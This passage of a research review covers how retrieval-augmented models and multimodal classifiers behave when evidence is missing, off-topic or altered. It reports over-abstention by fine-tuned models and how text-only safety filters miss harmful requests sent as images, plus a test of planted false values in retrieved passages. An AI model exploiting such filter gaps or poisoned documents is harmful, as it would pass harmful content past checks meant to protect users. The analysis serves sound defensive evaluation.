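3. It puts the most similar passages, often three to five, into a prompt with the question and an instruction on how to use them.
4. The language model writes an answer.

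The usual measure in the second step is cosine similarity. With e_q for the question's vector and e_d for the passage's:

similarity = (e_q · e_d) ÷ (‖e_q‖ × ‖e_d‖)

A basic retriever only ranks passages against each other, so it returns the top few even when none is useful. The prompt is then full of fluent text but lacks the evidence that should decide the answer.

### Relevant and sufficient documents

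One example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) is a question about which laboratory housed the "room 404" that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if the documents support at least one plausible answer to it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the documents add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can apply it to questions as users ask them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with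 human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases.

When the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, a model can answer from what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge), take an answer from the documents anyway, invent one that neither source supports, or abstain. For example, if someone asks which team Colin Kaepernick played for and the retriever returns passages about another quarterback, the model might recall the San Francisco 49ers, name the other player's team, make up a team, or reply that it can't tell. Researchers often can't determine the source from the answer alone, since a correct answer may be a lucky guess. They therefore also ask the questions "closed-book", without documents, to estimate what the model already knew.

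### Abstaining every time on off-topic passages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 37 distinct questions about well-known people and places. Each condition had 147 runs, including some repeats.

| Passages | Instruction | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for the question | Use only the passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
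| True but off-topic | Use only the passages | 0% | 100% |
| None | Use your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

For the first two rows, the prompt also instructed the model to reply "Not enough information" if the passages were insufficient. With off-topic passages it gave that reply every time, although the last row shows that it could answer most of the questions correctly without documents. It also lost some correct answers when given passages retrieved for the question. For example, it answered the Kaepernick question correctly without documents but abstained when retrieval missed the relevant passage.

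Fasolino concludes that documents replace parametric knowledge instead of competing with it. The table can't establish this, because the last two rows differ in both the passages and the instruction. The closed-book runs show what the model knew, but they don't show whether it would use that knowledge if it were given off-topic passages and allowed to answer from memory. A model that followed its instruction would produce the same results, and all 147 abstentions were correct under that instruction. Two more conditions would separate the effect of the passages from that of the instruction: off-topic passages with permission to use memory, and no passages with the strict instruction.

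### Answering wrongly from related passages

Joren and colleagues found that documents made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, GPT-4o on 34.4% and 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100% and 18.6%. These figures include questions whose documents contained the answer, where abstaining less is an improvement. Gemini almost certainly knew some of the answers even though it abstained on every question without documents. Joren and colleagues suggest that the 100% may reflect questions whose answers change over time.

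The results for insufficient documents alone are more informative. Of the 115 cases with human labels, 52 had insufficient documents.

| Insufficient documents | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

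All five models abstained at least half the time, but three also answered more than a third of the questions incorrectly. Rashtchian and Juan report a much larger effect for Gemma on a standard benchmark, where its rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The 10.2% appears to cover every question and the 66.1% only those with insufficient documents, so some of the increase may come from harder questions.

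Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved documents are insufficient. On three standard benchmarks, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered between a third and three fifths of the questions with insufficient documents. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and some the models could already answer without documents. In other cases the models combined the documents with knowledge from training. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The documents listed the film's actresses but not the role, so the model had to supply the role from training.

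It is hard to judge whether a model should have abstained when its documents are insufficient, because it may still be able to answer the question. Joren and colleagues' benchmarks consist of questions with known answers that could have been in the training data.

### Questions that neither source can answer

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests language models with questions about the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers keep adding items and creatures. The retriever searches the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The answers to 700 of the questions are in those pages, and the other 300 questions are about things that got their own wiki page only after that date. One of the 300 is about how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

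Thakur and colleagues asked models the 300 questions without documents to check whether they had learned the new pages in training. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended before any of the new pages existed. It must have been guessing from the game's general rules, so the other models' lower scores are not evidence that they had seen the new pages.

Thakur and colleagues' prompt let models use their own knowledge, unlike the strict instruction in Fasolino's test. They also separate abstention from premise denial, in which a model asserts without support that the thing in the question doesn't exist. For example, Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points, when the right answer is 4. In premise denial, the model concludes that something doesn't exist because its sources lack information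 about it, which can look like caution.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models. Most were open-weight, and the rest were smaller commercial models such as GPT-5 mini. They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. In the iterative condition, a model could request up to two more rounds of retrieval if it judged its passages insufficient.

| Average across configurations | No retrieval | One retrieval | Iterative retrieval |
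|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | about 50% | about 30% | about 36% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval roughly tripled abstention on unanswerable questions and nearly tripled accuracy on answerable ones. Further rounds undid a quarter of the gain in abstention and added almost no accuracy. For example, when GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a new creature, it invented three types without documents and correctly abstained after one retrieval. After more rounds, it found the page on Magma Cubes, equated the two creatures, and answered from that page.

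Extended reasoning did not help models detect that they lacked the answer. Without retrieval, it significantly lowered abstention in 8 of the 13 models where it could be switched on or off, and significantly raised it in none. In just over half of the cases where a model no longer abstained, it denied the question's premise instead. With retrieval, the effect of extended reasoning varied across models.

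### Memory in documents and memory in weights

Retrieval may help a model abstain because poor passages are visible in its context, whereas gaps in its parameters are not visible in the same way. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared retrieved memory with memory stored in parameters, using the same facts for both. A language model wrote conversation histories for 50 fictional users, and questions about facts that were in each history ("What city does this person currently live in?") and facts that weren't ("Has this person ever mentioned a peanut allergy?"). One system retrieved the five most similar chunks of a user's history. The other had no documents but used an adapter trained on that history.

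| Correct answers, Qwen3-4B | Fact in the history | Fact not in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, with a clause on abstaining | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Trained-in memory, no clause | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Trained-in memory, with the same clause | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The clause told the model to answer "no, we have not discussed that" if the retrieved chunks weren't relevant. Deng attributes the 99.0% to the model following this clause when it saw low-relevance chunks. When a fact is absent, even the best match scores low and looks irrelevant, while the adapter gives no such signal. Adding the clause to the trained-in memory system raised its score by 45 points, which closed about half of the original gap. The remaining gap of 46 points widened to 79 on Llama 3.1 8B.

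The retrieval system also got only 35.3% of the present facts right, so part of its success on absent facts may come from a general tendency to say "no". Averaging the two columns gives 67% for retrieval and 62% for trained-in memory with the clause, a much smaller advantage. A simple classifier that saw only the question could also tell with 85% accuracy whether the fact was present or absent, so a model could use the question's wording to decide when to say "no", without judging the chunks. This makes 99.0% a poor estimate of how well models recognise irrelevant documents, though it doesn't explain why trained-in memory did worse with the same questions and clause.

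### Why the results disagree

Retrieval raised abstention in DeclineCraft and lowered it in Joren and colleagues' tests. Much of this difference comes from how often the models abstained without documents, which averaged 17% in DeclineCraft and ranged from 34% to 100% in Joren and colleagues' tests. With insufficient documents, abstention rates were similar, averaging 56% in DeclineCraft and ranging from 50% to 73% on Joren and colleagues' human-labelled cases. The apparent effect of documents on abstention therefore depends heavily on the rate without them, which varies with the questions, the models and the prompt.

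The instruction is the best-supported explanation for Fasolino's 100%. Thakur and colleagues gave six models a prompt that allowed answers only from the supplied passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, close to Fasolino's result. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the usual prompt. Some of these refusals were unavoidable, because each model received one passage, which was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions.

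Restricting a model to the documents isn't enough by itself, though. In their main prompt, Joren and colleagues also told models to use "only the provided search results", but they didn't mention abstaining, and the models often gave wrong answers. Fasolino's prompt included both the restriction and the wording to use when declining to answer.

Models also seem to abstain less when the retrieved documents look more relevant. DeclineCraft questions begin with a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains, which leads the retriever to familiar pages. Removing the scenario raised abstention in all ten models tested, from an average of 50.9% to 57.4%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. Rewriting the search query and re-ranking the results, both meant to find more relevant passages, lowered it from 54.7% to 49.8%. These effects are modest,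 but every passage came from the same wiki, so even the least relevant ones were about *Minecraft*. The difference in abstention between nearly relevant passages and wholly unrelated ones could be much larger.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which chatbots with long-term memory answered a question although the conversation history didn't contain enough evidence. Another language model classified the cause of each error, and it attributed 66.6% of them to loosely related memories that made the question look answerable.

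Abstention rates also vary widely between models under the same conditions. With one round of retrieval, abstention on DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. Neither model size nor release date significantly predicted abstention, although larger models were more accurate on the answerable questions.

The choice of model is unlikely to explain Fasolino's result on its own, however, because Joren and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on questions with mostly on-topic documents. The prompt told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and some training examples had that as the right answer. It still gave wrong answers more often than it abstained. The two tests differ in the strictness of the instruction, the fine-tuning, the questions and how relevant the passages looked. The strict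 instruction and the plainly off-topic passages probably both contributed to Fasolino's result. Running one model on both off-topic and near-miss passages, with and without permission to use its memory, would show how much each contributes.

### Getting a model to abstain at the right time

Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved documents are insufficient, so a system that abstained in all such cases would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine a check of whether the documents are sufficient with the model's own estimate that its answer is right. A simple statistical model uses both to predict the risk of error, and the system abstains when that risk is above a chosen threshold. The largest improvement over using the model's confidence alone was a gain of more than 10 points in accuracy on the questions answered. This was for Gemma 27B on one benchmark,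 when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. On another benchmark, where Gemma rarely answered correctly, adding the sufficiency check gave no improvement.

Training a model to abstain can make it decline too much. Trust-Align is a fine-tuning method that teaches models to answer only from retrieved documents. When Thakur and colleagues tested a small Qwen2.5 model trained this way on DeclineCraft, it abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align teaches models not to give, so the test puts the trained model at a disadvantage. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, so a model can abstain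 often without declining too much.

### Documents that contradict what the model learned

A document can also contain an answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Early experiments created such conflicts by replacing a name in a passage, and a 2024 study also had a language model write whole passages supporting a false answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses name replacement to test three small open models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, gave the document's answer 71% of the time with ordinary documents and 56% with altered ones. Adding related but unhelpful passages to ordinary documents lowered the rate almost as much, to 59%.

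Instructions also affect this balance. On questions whose documents contained several false facts, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the document's answer 22.5% of the time with a plain prompt and 57.3% with a prompt designed to make models follow the document. On FaithEval, a benchmark in which the conflict lies in a chain of reasoning, the second prompt lowered the rate from 53.1% to 15.1%. Some of that drop may come from differently worded answers, because the measure counts only exact matches.

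A model's internal state contains signs of a conflict between the document and its knowledge even when its answer doesn't mention one. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, statements that contradicted a model's knowledge produced clearly different activations from statements that agreed with it, though irrelevant text blurred the difference. The researchers trained a probe to detect contradictions, marked the statements it flagged, and trained the model to pay more attention to them. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the document's answer 87.7% of the time on questions with several false facts. The probe was trained on pairs of original and altered facts, so it may detect any statement the model treats as implausible, not only contradictions.

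Following the document more closely helps only if the document is right. Fasolino also altered retrieved passages, as someone who controlled the document store could, by changing a name or number or inserting a "not". Among questions the model had answered correctly from clean passages, it failed on 35.7% with one altered passage and 72.0% with three. Many of these failures were abstentions. The model repeated a planted value in 10.8% of runs with one altered passage, 23.5% with two and 15.2% with three. Of the answers that repeated a planted value, 57.6% also stated that the passages were insufficient, so an abstention did not guarantee that the model had rejected the falsehood.

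## Classifiers and safety filters that lose a channel

Most classifiers return a label or a score for whatever they receive, so they can't report that evidence is missing, as a language model can when its documents don't contain the answer. A classifier that identifies dishes from a photograph and a description still names a dish when the description is missing. A safety filter that can't read an image still passes or blocks the request that came with it.

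### Film posters, food photographs and hateful memes

Later work on missing channels often starts from a test that Ma and colleagues published in 2022. They trained ViLT, a transformer that processes image patches and words together, on three datasets. The tasks were to name a film's genres from its poster and plot description, identify a dish from a photograph and accompanying text, and judge whether a meme was hateful. Every training example had both an image and text, but some test items had only the image.

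| Text available in testing | Film genres (F1) | Food (accuracy) | Hateful memes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 55.3 | 91.9 | 70.2 |
| 30% of items | 31.2 | 65.9 | 60.2 |
| 10% of items | 23.1 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| Separate model, trained and tested on images alone | 35.0 | 71.5 | 56.3 |

AUROC is the probability, here as a percentage, that the model scores a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50.

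On films and food, the model that had text for a tenth of the items did worse than one that had never seen any text. The gap can be estimated for food because accuracy is a simple average over items. If the model kept its 91.9% accuracy on photographs with text, it was right on only about 55% of those without. The results with text for 30% and 10% of items both give this figure. The image-only model was right on 71.5%, so training with text lowered the two-channel model's accuracy on photographs without text by about 17 points. The two-channel model would have needed text for roughly 45% of the items to match the image-only model.

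Modality competition would predict this result, because text is the stronger channel on both tasks. A text-only model identified 84.4% of the dishes. On the film task, Ma and colleagues also list a score of 35.0 for the two-channel model with no text, which is hard to reconcile with the score of 23.1 when a tenth of the items had text.

Results on the memes differ because the dataset's creators added "benign confounders", harmless memes meant to defeat any model that relies on only the image or only the text. For example, the caption "they belong here" can be friendly over a picture of a school and threatening over a picture of a prison. A model therefore learns little from either channel alone, and ViLT scored only 58.3 when trained on just the text.

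When a tenth of the memes had text, the two-channel model still scored higher than the image-only model, but mainly because the image-only model was barely better than guessing. With no text at all, the two-channel model fell to 54.9, slightly below the image-only model. Guessing scores 50, and the two-channel model lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing when the text was removed. The image-only model's advantage over guessing was less than a third of the two-channel model's original advantage.

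Low scores on food and on memes therefore have different causes. The food photographs contained evidence that the two-channel model had not learned to use, whereas a meme's image or text alone often doesn't contain the answer. The results of Ma and colleagues' remedy fit this explanation. They trained the network on three tasks at once, one using both channels, one using only the image and one using only the text, and blocked the single-channel tasks from drawing on the other channel. They also searched for the best layer at which to mix the channels. When 10% of the items had text, the score rose from 58.4 to 73.3 on food and from 23.1 to 37.3 on films, but only from 58.0 to 59.6 on memes.

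### Learned stand-ins and markers for missing data

Instead of filling a missing channel with a placeholder, Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, estimate it from the channel that remains:

1. A separate pretrained encoder reads each channel. Besides its usual summary of that channel, it produces a second vector, the proxy, which estimates the summary of the other channel.
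2. On training examples with both channels, the program penalises the distance between each proxy and the real summary it should match. It also uses modality dropout.
3. If the text is missing, the system adds the image's summary to the image's proxy for the text and classifies the sum. If both channels are present, it adds the two real summaries.

When only 30% of items had text, in both training and testing, this method reached an F1 of 52.6 on film genres, compared with 43.2 for the next best method, and 80.4% accuracy on food, compared with 78.8%. When images were scarce instead, its lead shrank to 4.2 points on films and 0.4 on food.

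The system computes a proxy for the text from the image, so the proxy can't contain anything that isn't in the image. It helps because it gives the later layers an input they can handle and draws on what usually accompanies such an image. For example, the likely plot for a poster of a spaceship helps predict the film's genre. Guessing a meme's caption from its picture is a poor way to tell whether the meme is hateful, because the collection deliberately includes pictures with captions that make such guesses unreliable.

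Another approach uses prompts, which are learned vectors that a system adds to the network's input or inner layers. Reza and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Lee and colleagues that learns a separate set of prompts for each combination of available channels, so the network can process a photograph without text differently from one with text. Other researchers later got similar results with only one set per channel. The next best method in Reza and colleagues' film and food comparisons also used prompts.

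A gap can also cover part of a channel, as when a microphone cuts out for a few seconds. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, predict whether a speaker's sentiment is negative, neutral or positive from words, voice and face. Their system puts a learned marker in place of each missing stretch. It also combines a three-channel model with a text-only one, whose share of the decision depends on f, the fraction of words still available:

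weight of the text-only model = 0.8 × f²

The text-only model gets a weight of 0.8 when every word is available, 0.2 when half are, and zero when none are.

The system's macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three classes, was 0.655 on complete clips and 0.634 when clips lost 40% of one or more channels. It fell to 0.454 without any text. When every channel is missing, the system gives every clip the same default answer and scores 0.148.

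These figures are probably somewhat high. Kong and colleagues looked at results on the test clips during development. They also hid words only after a language model had processed the whole sentence, so the representations of the remaining words could contain information about the hidden ones. When they deleted the words beforehand, macro-F1 with 40% gaps fell from 0.639 to 0.607 on a separate set of clips.

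### Changing the geometry of a model

Sui and colleagues compared their image-text classifiers with matching text-only ones, looking at the input directions to which each layer responds most strongly. The more that training with images had rotated these directions, the more accuracy the classifier lost when the images were removed. The correlation was 0.91 across 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, after adjusting for differences between model families.

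One remedy rotates the directions in one layer back towards those of the text-only classifier. On inputs without images, this beat the next best method in the main comparison by 1.3 to 2.4 F1 points on three datasets. Ordinary retraining on examples with and without images often recovers more. On a task of judging whether a sentence follows from a picture, retraining raised one classifier's F1 without images by 13.6 points, compared with 8.1 for the rotation, but it lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1. On the vision-language model BLIP-2, retraining added 4.4 points and the rotation almost nothing.

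The rotation also requires a text-only classifier as its reference. A system that kept this classifier could switch to it whenever an image was missing, so the rotation's main practical benefit is having only one model to run.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, instead add a geometric penalty during training. Let d be the distance between a network's representations of the same example in two channels, and τ a tolerance:

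penalty = (d − τ)² if d is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise

The penalty keeps the two representations of an example close enough to capture the same basic content. It has no effect when the distance between them is within the tolerance, so each channel can keep information that the other lacks. A second term pushes the representations of different examples apart.

Xia and colleagues tested this on recognising human activities from three kinds of radio sensor. Average accuracy over all seven combinations of sensors rose by 1.3 points in one system and 3.9 in another. With all three sensors present, the gains were 0.9 and 4.6 points, so the method seems to improve recognition in general, not just when sensors are missing.

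### Is a damaged channel worse than an absent one?

Whether a system should discard a badly damaged channel and use one of these remedies depends on whether the damaged evidence still helps. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, asked 14 models 273 multiple-choice questions that came with text, sound, and either pictures or video. They damaged the channels in 14 ways, such as deleting words, adding noise to the picture or muting part of the sound. Annotators discarded damaged pictures and sounds that people could no longer interpret.

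Kang and colleagues report that, on average, damaged vision was 1.9 percentage points more harmful than no vision, and damaged sound was 2.7 points more harmful than no sound. Damaged text was 4.3 points less harmful than no text. They don't name the kind of damage behind these averages, but their table of results for each model allows a closer comparison. The heaviest damage in that table deleted 70% of the words, added strong noise to the picture or muted 70% of the sound.

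| Channel | Average accuracy lost when absent | Average accuracy lost under the most harmful heavy damage |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16.4 points | 11.3 points (deleted words) |
| Vision | 12.6 points | 11.4 points (noise) |
| Sound | 5.7 points | 7.5 points (muted stretches) |

The result for text is sound, since even a text missing most of its words was better than no text. The result for vision does not follow from these figures, because 9 of the 14 models did better with noisy pictures than with blank ones, even though noise was the most harmful of the seven kinds of visual damage.

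Muting most of the audio track lowered scores more than silencing all of it, while distorting the sound lowered them by less than a point. These figures are not based on the same questions, because annotators discarded more than half of the heavily muted clips. Kang and colleagues think the remaining clips were probably the easier ones, in which case muting does more harm than its figure suggests.

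"Absent" here means blank frames or a silent track, so these results may not hold when a model receives no input at all.

The additive rule for conflicts between text and images suggests that a damaged channel should be worse than a missing one only when what remains favours a wrong answer, as a sentence might if it lost the word "not". A missing channel adds no evidence for any answer, so a damaged channel that still favours the right answer, even weakly, should help.

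One result suggests that models also give a damaged channel the wrong weight. With the same heavy noise in the picture, all 14 models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points lower when the text had lost 30% of its words than when it had lost 70%. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely differently on the picture when the text is more visibly damaged, but they caution that the comparison doesn't identify the mechanism. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they answered the same questions and several are versions of one another.

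Much of the damage left people enough evidence to answer. On questions whose original answer was still defensible, the worst visual damage lowered human accuracy by 2.2 points and the models' accuracy by 11.0 points. The models were also often confident when they were wrong. In four models that Kang and colleagues examined more closely, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17% on intact inputs to 32% when all three channels were damaged.

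### Abstaining when channels disagree

A channel can also be intact but show the wrong thing. Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models, now fairly old, by replacing channels with material about other subjects. When they replaced all three channels, abstaining was nearly always right, but the models abstained in 13% to 81% of cases. When they replaced two, the models abstained in 5% to 44% of cases, although people judged abstaining to be right in only 1% to 2%.

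The models that abstained most often when they should also tended to abstain when they shouldn't. On one half of the benchmark, Gemini 2.0 abstained in 81% of cases when all three channels were replaced and 44% when two were. VideoLLaMA2 abstained in 15% and 5%, respectively. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from how readily they abstain in general, and only part from how well they detect insufficient evidence. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step lowered its rates to 51% and 24%.

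Gemini 2.5's confidence gave little warning either. The model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 99.7% when all three channels agreed and 96.9% when all three had been replaced. A system that sent cases to a person when the model's confidence fell below 90% would have caught few of the cases with replaced channels.

### Filters that can't read a channel

A safety filter is a classifier that screens requests to an AI system or posts on a platform and flags the harmful ones. Some filters read only text, even when the system they protect accepts other channels. In an August 2026 evaluation, two text-only filters flagged 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests. When the content arrived through a channel they don't read, neither flagged any. A multimodal filter flagged 99 in both cases.

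The two text-only filters differed by 19 requests on text and not at all on the other channel. A filter's score depends only on what it reads, so the score is the same whether an unread attachment contains a holiday photograph or a harmful request. Accuracy on text therefore doesn't measure how well a filter handles unread attachments. The filter receives a complete, undamaged and often innocuous text, with no sign that anything is missing.

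An overall detection rate can hide this gap. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests in text and none in images. It catches 93% overall if 2% of the harmful requests in its test set are images, but only about 48% if half are. The share of images in the test set is also a poor guide to the share in later use, because people who want to avoid the filter can choose which channel to use.

The multimodal filter caught 99 of the 100 requests, which shows that a filter can cover both channels. We also need its false alarm rate to judge whether it is a good filter, because a filter that flagged every request would catch all 100.

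### Reading a channel but giving it too little weight

A filter can also read a channel but give it too little weight. For example, harmful content in an image might raise the filter's score every time but never past the threshold for a flag, so the flags alone don't always show whether the filter reads the image. A tester can check by replacing harmful content in one channel with harmless content, keeping the rest of the request fixed, and comparing the scores. If the scores never change, the filter is not using the channel. If they change in the right direction but seldom cross the threshold, the filter is underweighting it.

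If a filter gives a channel too little weight, more training can correct this, for instance on cases where the harm is detectable only in that channel. Ma and colleagues' image-only training task works in a similar way. But more training on text won't help a filter that never receives the image.

When a safety filter can't read a channel, such as images, a developer can add a component that reads it or convert its content to text before filtering. Conversion is simpler but loses information, and a written description of a picture may omit the detail that makes it harmful. The developer can also hold back any request with an attachment that the filter can't read. Ordinary software can detect such attachments without understanding them, but this approach also holds back harmless requests.

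### When harm lies in the combination

Separate filters can miss harmful content even when together they read every channel. In the hateful-meme collection, a text filter could correctly pass a meme's words and an image filter could correctly pass its picture, even though the two are hateful together.

Sui and colleagues' tests on the same collection show how hard it is to moderate memes when the picture is missing. Their image-text classifier reached an F1 of 57.6 when they filled the gap with a simple placeholder. Three published methods for handling missing channels did worse, at 56.6, 48.8 and 47.6. Rotating one layer towards the text-only classifier gave the best result, at only 60.9. They point out that many earlier methods assume more channels, or channels that are missing from only some examples. Here there were only two channels, and the picture was missing from every test item,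 leaving only the caption.

A moderation system that receives only a meme's caption often has too little evidence to tell whether the meme is harmful. Unless its developers plan for this, the classifier will still return a score, and the system will allow or block the meme based on that score. Allowing every meme the system can't assess would let through those whose harm depends on the picture, while blocking them all would remove many harmless posts. Sending these memes to a human moderator avoids both errors, provided the moderator can see the picture.

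## Classifiers whose subjects choose what to withhold

When a classifier loses a channel by accident, the loss is usually unrelated to what the channel would have shown. This changes if the people it judges can choose what it receives. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of American colleges that accept admission test scores from either the SAT or the ACT. Many applicants take both tests and leave out a score that would hurt them. The college can't tell them apart from applicants who took only one test, perhaps because of scheduling. Its classifier has to fall back on the remaining score and whatever it can infer from the other's absence.

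### Missing at random and not at random

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. A textbook page, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains the resulting terms with a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, the lost readings are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and the analyst knows the surface each time, the readings are missing at random, because losses on any given surface are random. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the readings are missing not at random, and a missing reading is evidence of a heavy object.

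For a college that knows an applicant's grades g but may not see the test score s, the score is missing at random if:

P(score missing | g, s) = P(score missing | g) for every value of s

If applicants hide low scores, the left-hand side depends on s even among applicants with the same grades, so the condition fails.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that researchers use the term in two senses. Rubin's condition concerns only the gaps that occurred in a particular dataset, while a stronger version covers every gap that could have occurred. If a college's past files are all complete, they meet Rubin's condition trivially, but its classifier needs the stronger one because future applicants may leave gaps that no past applicant left.

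Modality dropout makes data missing completely at random. The training program hides the scores of strong and weak applicants equally often, so a missing score doesn't make an applicant more likely to be weak. The classifier therefore learns to judge from the remaining evidence and give the gap no weight. Ignoring the gap is also right if the gaps depend only on information available to the classifier, such as the applicant's school, but it is wrong if applicants hide their low scores.

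### How much an absence reveals

Suppose that 1% of cases are bad, and that the signal that should decide is missing in 5% of good cases and 40% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | Signal present | Signal missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good cases | 9,405 | 495 |
| Bad cases | 60 | 40 |
| Share that are bad | 0.6% | 7.5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(bad | missing) = (0.40 × 0.01) ÷ (0.40 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.075

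The gap is eight times as common in bad cases as in good ones, so it multiplies the odds of a bad case by eight. A classifier that treats the gap as random leaves its estimate of the probability of a bad case at 1%.

A classifier trained on real cases, with a marker for the missing signal, could learn that 7.5% of cases without the signal are bad. But that figure holds only while people behave as they did in the training data. If everyone with a bad case began to withhold the signal, 100 of the 595 cases without it would be bad, or 17%. Krishnaswamy and colleagues stress that the choice of classifier affects which data go missing, because the classifier creates the incentive to withhold.

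### Training against the worst deletions

A developer can train a classifier to handle the most harmful deletions instead of guessing what people will withhold. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treat training as a game in which the developer picks the classifier's weights and an opponent then deletes up to K features from each example. The game limits deletions because an opponent who could delete every feature would leave nothing to classify.

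Their classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results, and a deleted feature counts as zero. If the right label y is +1 or −1, feature j contributes y × w_j × x_j towards the right answer. The opponent does the most damage by deleting the K features that contribute most, so the loss on one example is:

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − sum of all contributions + sum of the K largest contributions)

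Suppose three words in an email contribute 2.0, 0.4 and 0.4 towards the right answer. The total is 2.8 and the ordinary loss is zero, but deleting the strongest word leaves 0.8 and raises the loss to 0.2. If the words contribute 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 instead, the total is still 2.8, but deleting the strongest leaves 1.8 and the loss stays at zero. Training on the worst-case loss therefore favours classifiers that spread their reliance over many features. Globerson and Roweis showed that finding the best weights is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

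They compared the method, FDROP, with an ordinary support vector machine, a linear classifier. They trained both to tell apart pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, using 50 pictures of each digit, and then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test picture. FDROP's error rate rose less. On a public collection of emails, FDROP filtered spam better even when no words were deleted. On emails from one author's own mailbox, it lost its lead once more than 20 words were deleted, at which point both classifiers did no better than always choosing the more common label.

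All these tests deleted features at random, although spammers choose their words deliberately. Two later papers used the same kind of test to argue against worst-case training. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) trained classifiers for the average random deletion, beat FDROP on handwritten digits and concluded that the average case is better to prepare for. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) also reported lower error rates than FDROP's, especially when more than half the features were deleted. Training for random deletion unsurprisingly works best under random deletion, and neither comparison shows which method would hold up better against someone who chose the deletions.

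FDROP is also poorly suited to college applicants because it guards against an adversary who tries to cause mistakes, and who would therefore delete a strong applicant's best scores. Strong applicants want to get in and have no reason to hide high scores, so FDROP loses some accuracy by guarding against deletions that nobody would make. And because a deleted feature adds nothing to the total, the classifier can't penalize an applicant for a suspicious gap.

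### Rules under which withholding never pays

Krishnaswamy and colleagues start from what applicants want. They assume that applicants know the rule, prefer acceptance, and can hide features but not alter them. Write f(x) = 1 if the college accepts application x and 0 if it rejects it, and x → x′ if an applicant can turn x into x′ by hiding something. A classifier is truthful if:

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x → x′

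Under such a rule, hiding a score can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. In their example, each score is either high or low. The college wants to accept applicants who took only the ACT and did well, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because the second group can hide the SAT score and look like the first. Given the proportions in the example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups.

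Restricting the search to truthful rules does not reduce accuracy. For any other rule, the college can work out the best result each applicant could get by hiding something and give them that result directly. The outcomes are the same, and nobody has to hide anything.

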